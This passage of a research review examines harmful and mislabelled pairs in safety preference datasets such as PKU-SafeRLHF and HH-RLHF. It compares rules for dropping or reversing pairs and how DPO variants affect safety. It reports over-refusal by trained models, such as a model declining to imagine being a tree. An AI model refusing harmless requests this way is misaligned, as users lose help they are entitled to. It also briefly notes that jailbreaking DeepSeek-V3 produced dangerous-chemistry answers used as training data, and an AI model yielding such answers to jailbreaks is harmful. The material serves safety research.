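| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Preferred answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
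| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept (safe preferred, unsafe rejected) | 6,962 | 3,969 |

GPT-4o-mini found three times as many useful pairs in HH-RLHF as Llama Guard did, in less than a third of the data. The size of a "clean" dataset therefore depends heavily on the tool used to clean it.

The 6.6% is consistent with the audit's 43.7%. The sample of 49,388 pairs is larger than the red-teaming half, so many of its pairs must come from the helpfulness half. The sample also leaves out longer conversations, which tend to get worse as they go on.

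In HH-RLHF, "rejected" means less helpful in the helpfulness half and more harmful in the red-teaming half. Kumar and colleagues use only the first meaning when they explain why so many rejected answers are safe. Their example is a request for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, where "Sure, what's your question?" was chosen over a polite refusal. The audit lists the same request among the red-teaming prompts. If the pair comes from that half, a worker marked the refusal as the more harmful answer, which looks like a mistake. Such mistakes would be unsurprising, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only 63% of the time.

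They also describe the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", which is too strong. An inverted pair would have an unsafe preferred answer and a safe rejected one, but their judge found only 2.1% of the rejected answers safe. In most pairs, both answers are harmful and the annotators correctly chose the less harmful one, but a relative label doesn't show that the preferred answer is harmful too.

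### Rules for removing and relabelling pairs

Recent safety work handles such pairs in several ways. Feng and colleagues (for HH-RLHF) and Kumar and colleagues keep only pairs with a safe preferred answer and a harmful rejected one. SafeDPO also uses pairs in which both answers are safe, and reverses pairs in which only the preferred answer is harmful. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares its own method with a simple "safe-first" rule, under which the more helpful answer is preferred if both are harmless, and the harmless answer is preferred if only one is.

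| Preferred / rejected answer | Feng, Kumar and their colleagues | SafeDPO | Safe-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / harmful | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Harmful / safe | Drop | Reverse | Reverse |
| Harmful / harmful | Drop | Drop | No rule |
| Safe / safe | Drop | Keep | Keep, with the more helpful answer first |

The last row, pairs of safe answers ranked by helpfulness, matters for over-refusal. If a dataset only ranks safe answers above harmful ones, it mostly teaches a model to refuse. Pairs of safe answers teach the model that some safe answers are better than others. Feng and colleagues dropped these safe pairs from their safety data but added general pairs from other datasets, which serve much the same purpose.

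*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses risk scores instead of yes-or-no labels. It drops a pair if the two answers have similar scores, because the contrast is too weak to teach much. It also drops a pair if the preferred answer is not safe enough by an absolute standard, so that the model does not merely learn to rank harmful answers.

The second of these filters is easy to forget even when the scores exist. For a Japanese model, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each safety prompt and having another language model score their safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer is labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring rejected. Under that rule alone, an answer that scored 2 would be preferred if the other three scored 1, and the resulting pair would not include the judge's absolute scores.

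General methods for handling wrong labels don't solve this problem, because a pair of harmful answers can be in the right order, and even a perfect error detector wouldn't flag it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reviews several of these methods. Some soften each label to allow for errors. If a developer assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, softening sets the ideal score gap between the two answers at about 2.2, whereas ordinary training would keep widening it. Other methods give doubtful pairs less weight, filter them out or correct them. All of these are useful against mistakes like the one about the senator's address.

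Relabelling can't help with those pairs either, because neither answer should be preferred. The remedy is to add an acceptable answer. Feng and colleagues did something similar for hazardous molecules and proteins. They built 4,000 pairs in which the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a complete response obtained by jailbreaking DeepSeek-V3. These pairs give a model trained on them a clear contrast, but they also form a collection of detailed answers on dangerous chemistry that someone has to keep secure.

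### Whether cleaning makes models safer

Direct evidence on how removing doubtful pairs affects a preference model is more limited than one might expect from the number of cleaning methods. A fair test would train the same model on the same dataset twice, once with those pairs and once without them.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) come closest to showing what a preference model learns from harm labels. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, most of which are inactive at any moment. From 16,384 patterns, they picked 32 that were related to safety and whose activity differed clearly between preferred and rejected answers. One was active on text that promotes explicit or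 discriminatory content.

Shi and colleagues then scored each pair by comparing its two answers. The score was higher when the preferred answer showed the safe patterns more strongly, and the unsafe ones less strongly, than the rejected answer. They removed a small number of the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The new models did better on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the right answer. The original models already scored 92.3 and 94.9 out of 100, so there was little room for improvement. The test also doesn't measure the behaviour of a chatbot trained with the reward model.

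They also reversed the labels on a small number of the highest-scoring pairs, which made the reward models much worse at safety but hardly affected their scores on ordinary chat. This is arguably the more useful result for a developer, because it shows that a few wrong labels on the clearest pairs can do serious damage that a test of general quality would not reveal. It makes sense to check those pairs before the borderline ones.

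Cherednichenko and Klypa compared DPO with SafeDPO by training the same models on PKU-SafeRLHF with each method. The two methods made the models about equally safe, and both increased over-refusal, so SafeDPO's rules for dropping and reversing pairs brought no obvious benefit. If plain DPO used the harmlessness ranking, which already places every safe answer above every unsafe one, SafeDPO had no pairs to reverse. The comparison would then test only the combined effect of SafeDPO's other changes, which are dropping pairs with two unsafe answers and requiring a wider gap when only one answer is safe.

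### When the training method matters more than the labels

The same study suggests that DPO itself causes part of the trouble. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO uses only a difference, in this case between how much each answer's likelihood has changed. It can widen that difference by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that in Gemma 2, both DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred answers markedly less likely than before training. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the dataset, which nobody has judged, and some of it may go to needless refusals.

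Their alternative, Suan, makes two changes. It gives less weight to pairs that the model already gets right. If Δ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write the preferred answer than the rejected one, the weight is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ + 1))

When Δ is 3, the weight is about 0.02, so the pair has almost no effect on training. When Δ is −3, the weight is about 0.88. Suan also penalises each answer separately for becoming much more or much less likely than it was at the start, which provides a fixed reference point that the difference doesn't.

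Across eight families of open models, Suan on average made the models nearly as safe as DPO did, with less over-refusal and better answers. IPO, an earlier variant of DPO, also avoided over-refusal but made the models only slightly safer. All these methods used the same labels, so much of the over-refusal must come from how DPO uses them. The size of Suan's advantage is less certain, because the researchers tuned Suan's settings but ran its competitors with the default settings from earlier papers.

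Kumar and colleagues found that the training method had an equally large effect. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training other people had removed. These models gave harmful answers to about 85% of the prompts in three safety tests. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned pairs cut this to 23.5%, while training on the same pairs in three stages, from easy to hard, cut it to 9.9%. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer before this training was closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one.

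Over-refusal on XSTest averaged at most 1.6% for every model, compared with 16% to 34% in the audit. Cleaning may not explain the difference, because Kumar and colleagues trained every model on cleaned data and had no uncleaned version to compare. They also started from modern chatbots that could already answer ordinary questions, whereas the audit used models from 2019 to 2023 that had never been chatbots. The results show that a model can become much safer on cleaned pairs while rarely refusing harmless requests, but not that the original pairs would have produced a worse result.

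Their cleaned pairs almost certainly still include some harmful preferred answers. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's safety labels on 93% of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labelled an unsafe answer safe. It had labelled 100 of the answers safe, so about one in eight of those were unsafe. The rate could be quite different for the preferred answers in the training data.

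Well-labelled pairs can also fail to make a model safer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. One used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers, and another used pairs the model had generated itself. None of them worked, and the developers moved on to supervised training on examples of good answers. The model has a billion parameters, far fewer than most chatbots, so the result may not hold for larger models.

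When Feng and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3 8B after supervised training, the share of harmful answers on the HarmBench test rose from 24% to 48%. Half of the pairs they set aside for the same stage of their own method came from Chatbot Arena. If they also trained the DPO model on this mixture, votes against refusals may have cancelled out some of the safety training. Their own method, which makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers, reduced the rate to 0%.

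Such failures may occur because the two answers in a pair are too alike. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) reports that supervised training on HH-RLHF made a model less harmful, but that adding DPO on the same data brought no further improvement. The paper suggests that the same model probably wrote both answers in most pairs, which left little for DPO to learn from. DPO did help with the paper's own dataset, whose preferred and rejected answers came from different sources. The HH-RLHF version was also overcautious, replying "I don't think I can do that" when asked to imagine being a tree as loggers arrived.

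When training a chatbot, dropping pairs with two harmful answers is a reasonable default, especially if the method starts by imitating the preferred answers. The case for this is based more on how the training works than on experiments, since none of these studies compares the same chatbot trained on kept, dropped and relabelled versions of the same pairs. A developer who trains a separate preference model has less to gain from dropping them, because that model can learn from them that detailed harmful instructions are worse than vague ones, as long as other pairs show it what a good refusal looks like.

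### Evidence from pretraining

Two studies from 2025 examined harmful text in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on different mixtures of clean text and posts from 4chan, a forum known for its toxicity. Models that had seen some toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly inside the network, so the researchers could suppress it afterwards with less damage to other abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and showed no loss of unrelated abilities, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The results are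 compatible, though one seems to favour keeping harmful text and the other removing it, because a model may need to recognise an insult in order to avoid it but doesn't need to know how to grow a pathogen. Neither result carries over directly to preference data. Pretraining text has no labels and teaches a model what people write, whereas a preference pair trains it to favour one answer over another. A harmful answer pushes the model away from harm if it is labelled as rejected and towards harm if it is labelled as preferred, so the labels matter more than the amount of harmful text. Preference datasets are also much smaller, so removing a few thousand pairs about pathogens won't make a model forget what it learned from billions of pages.
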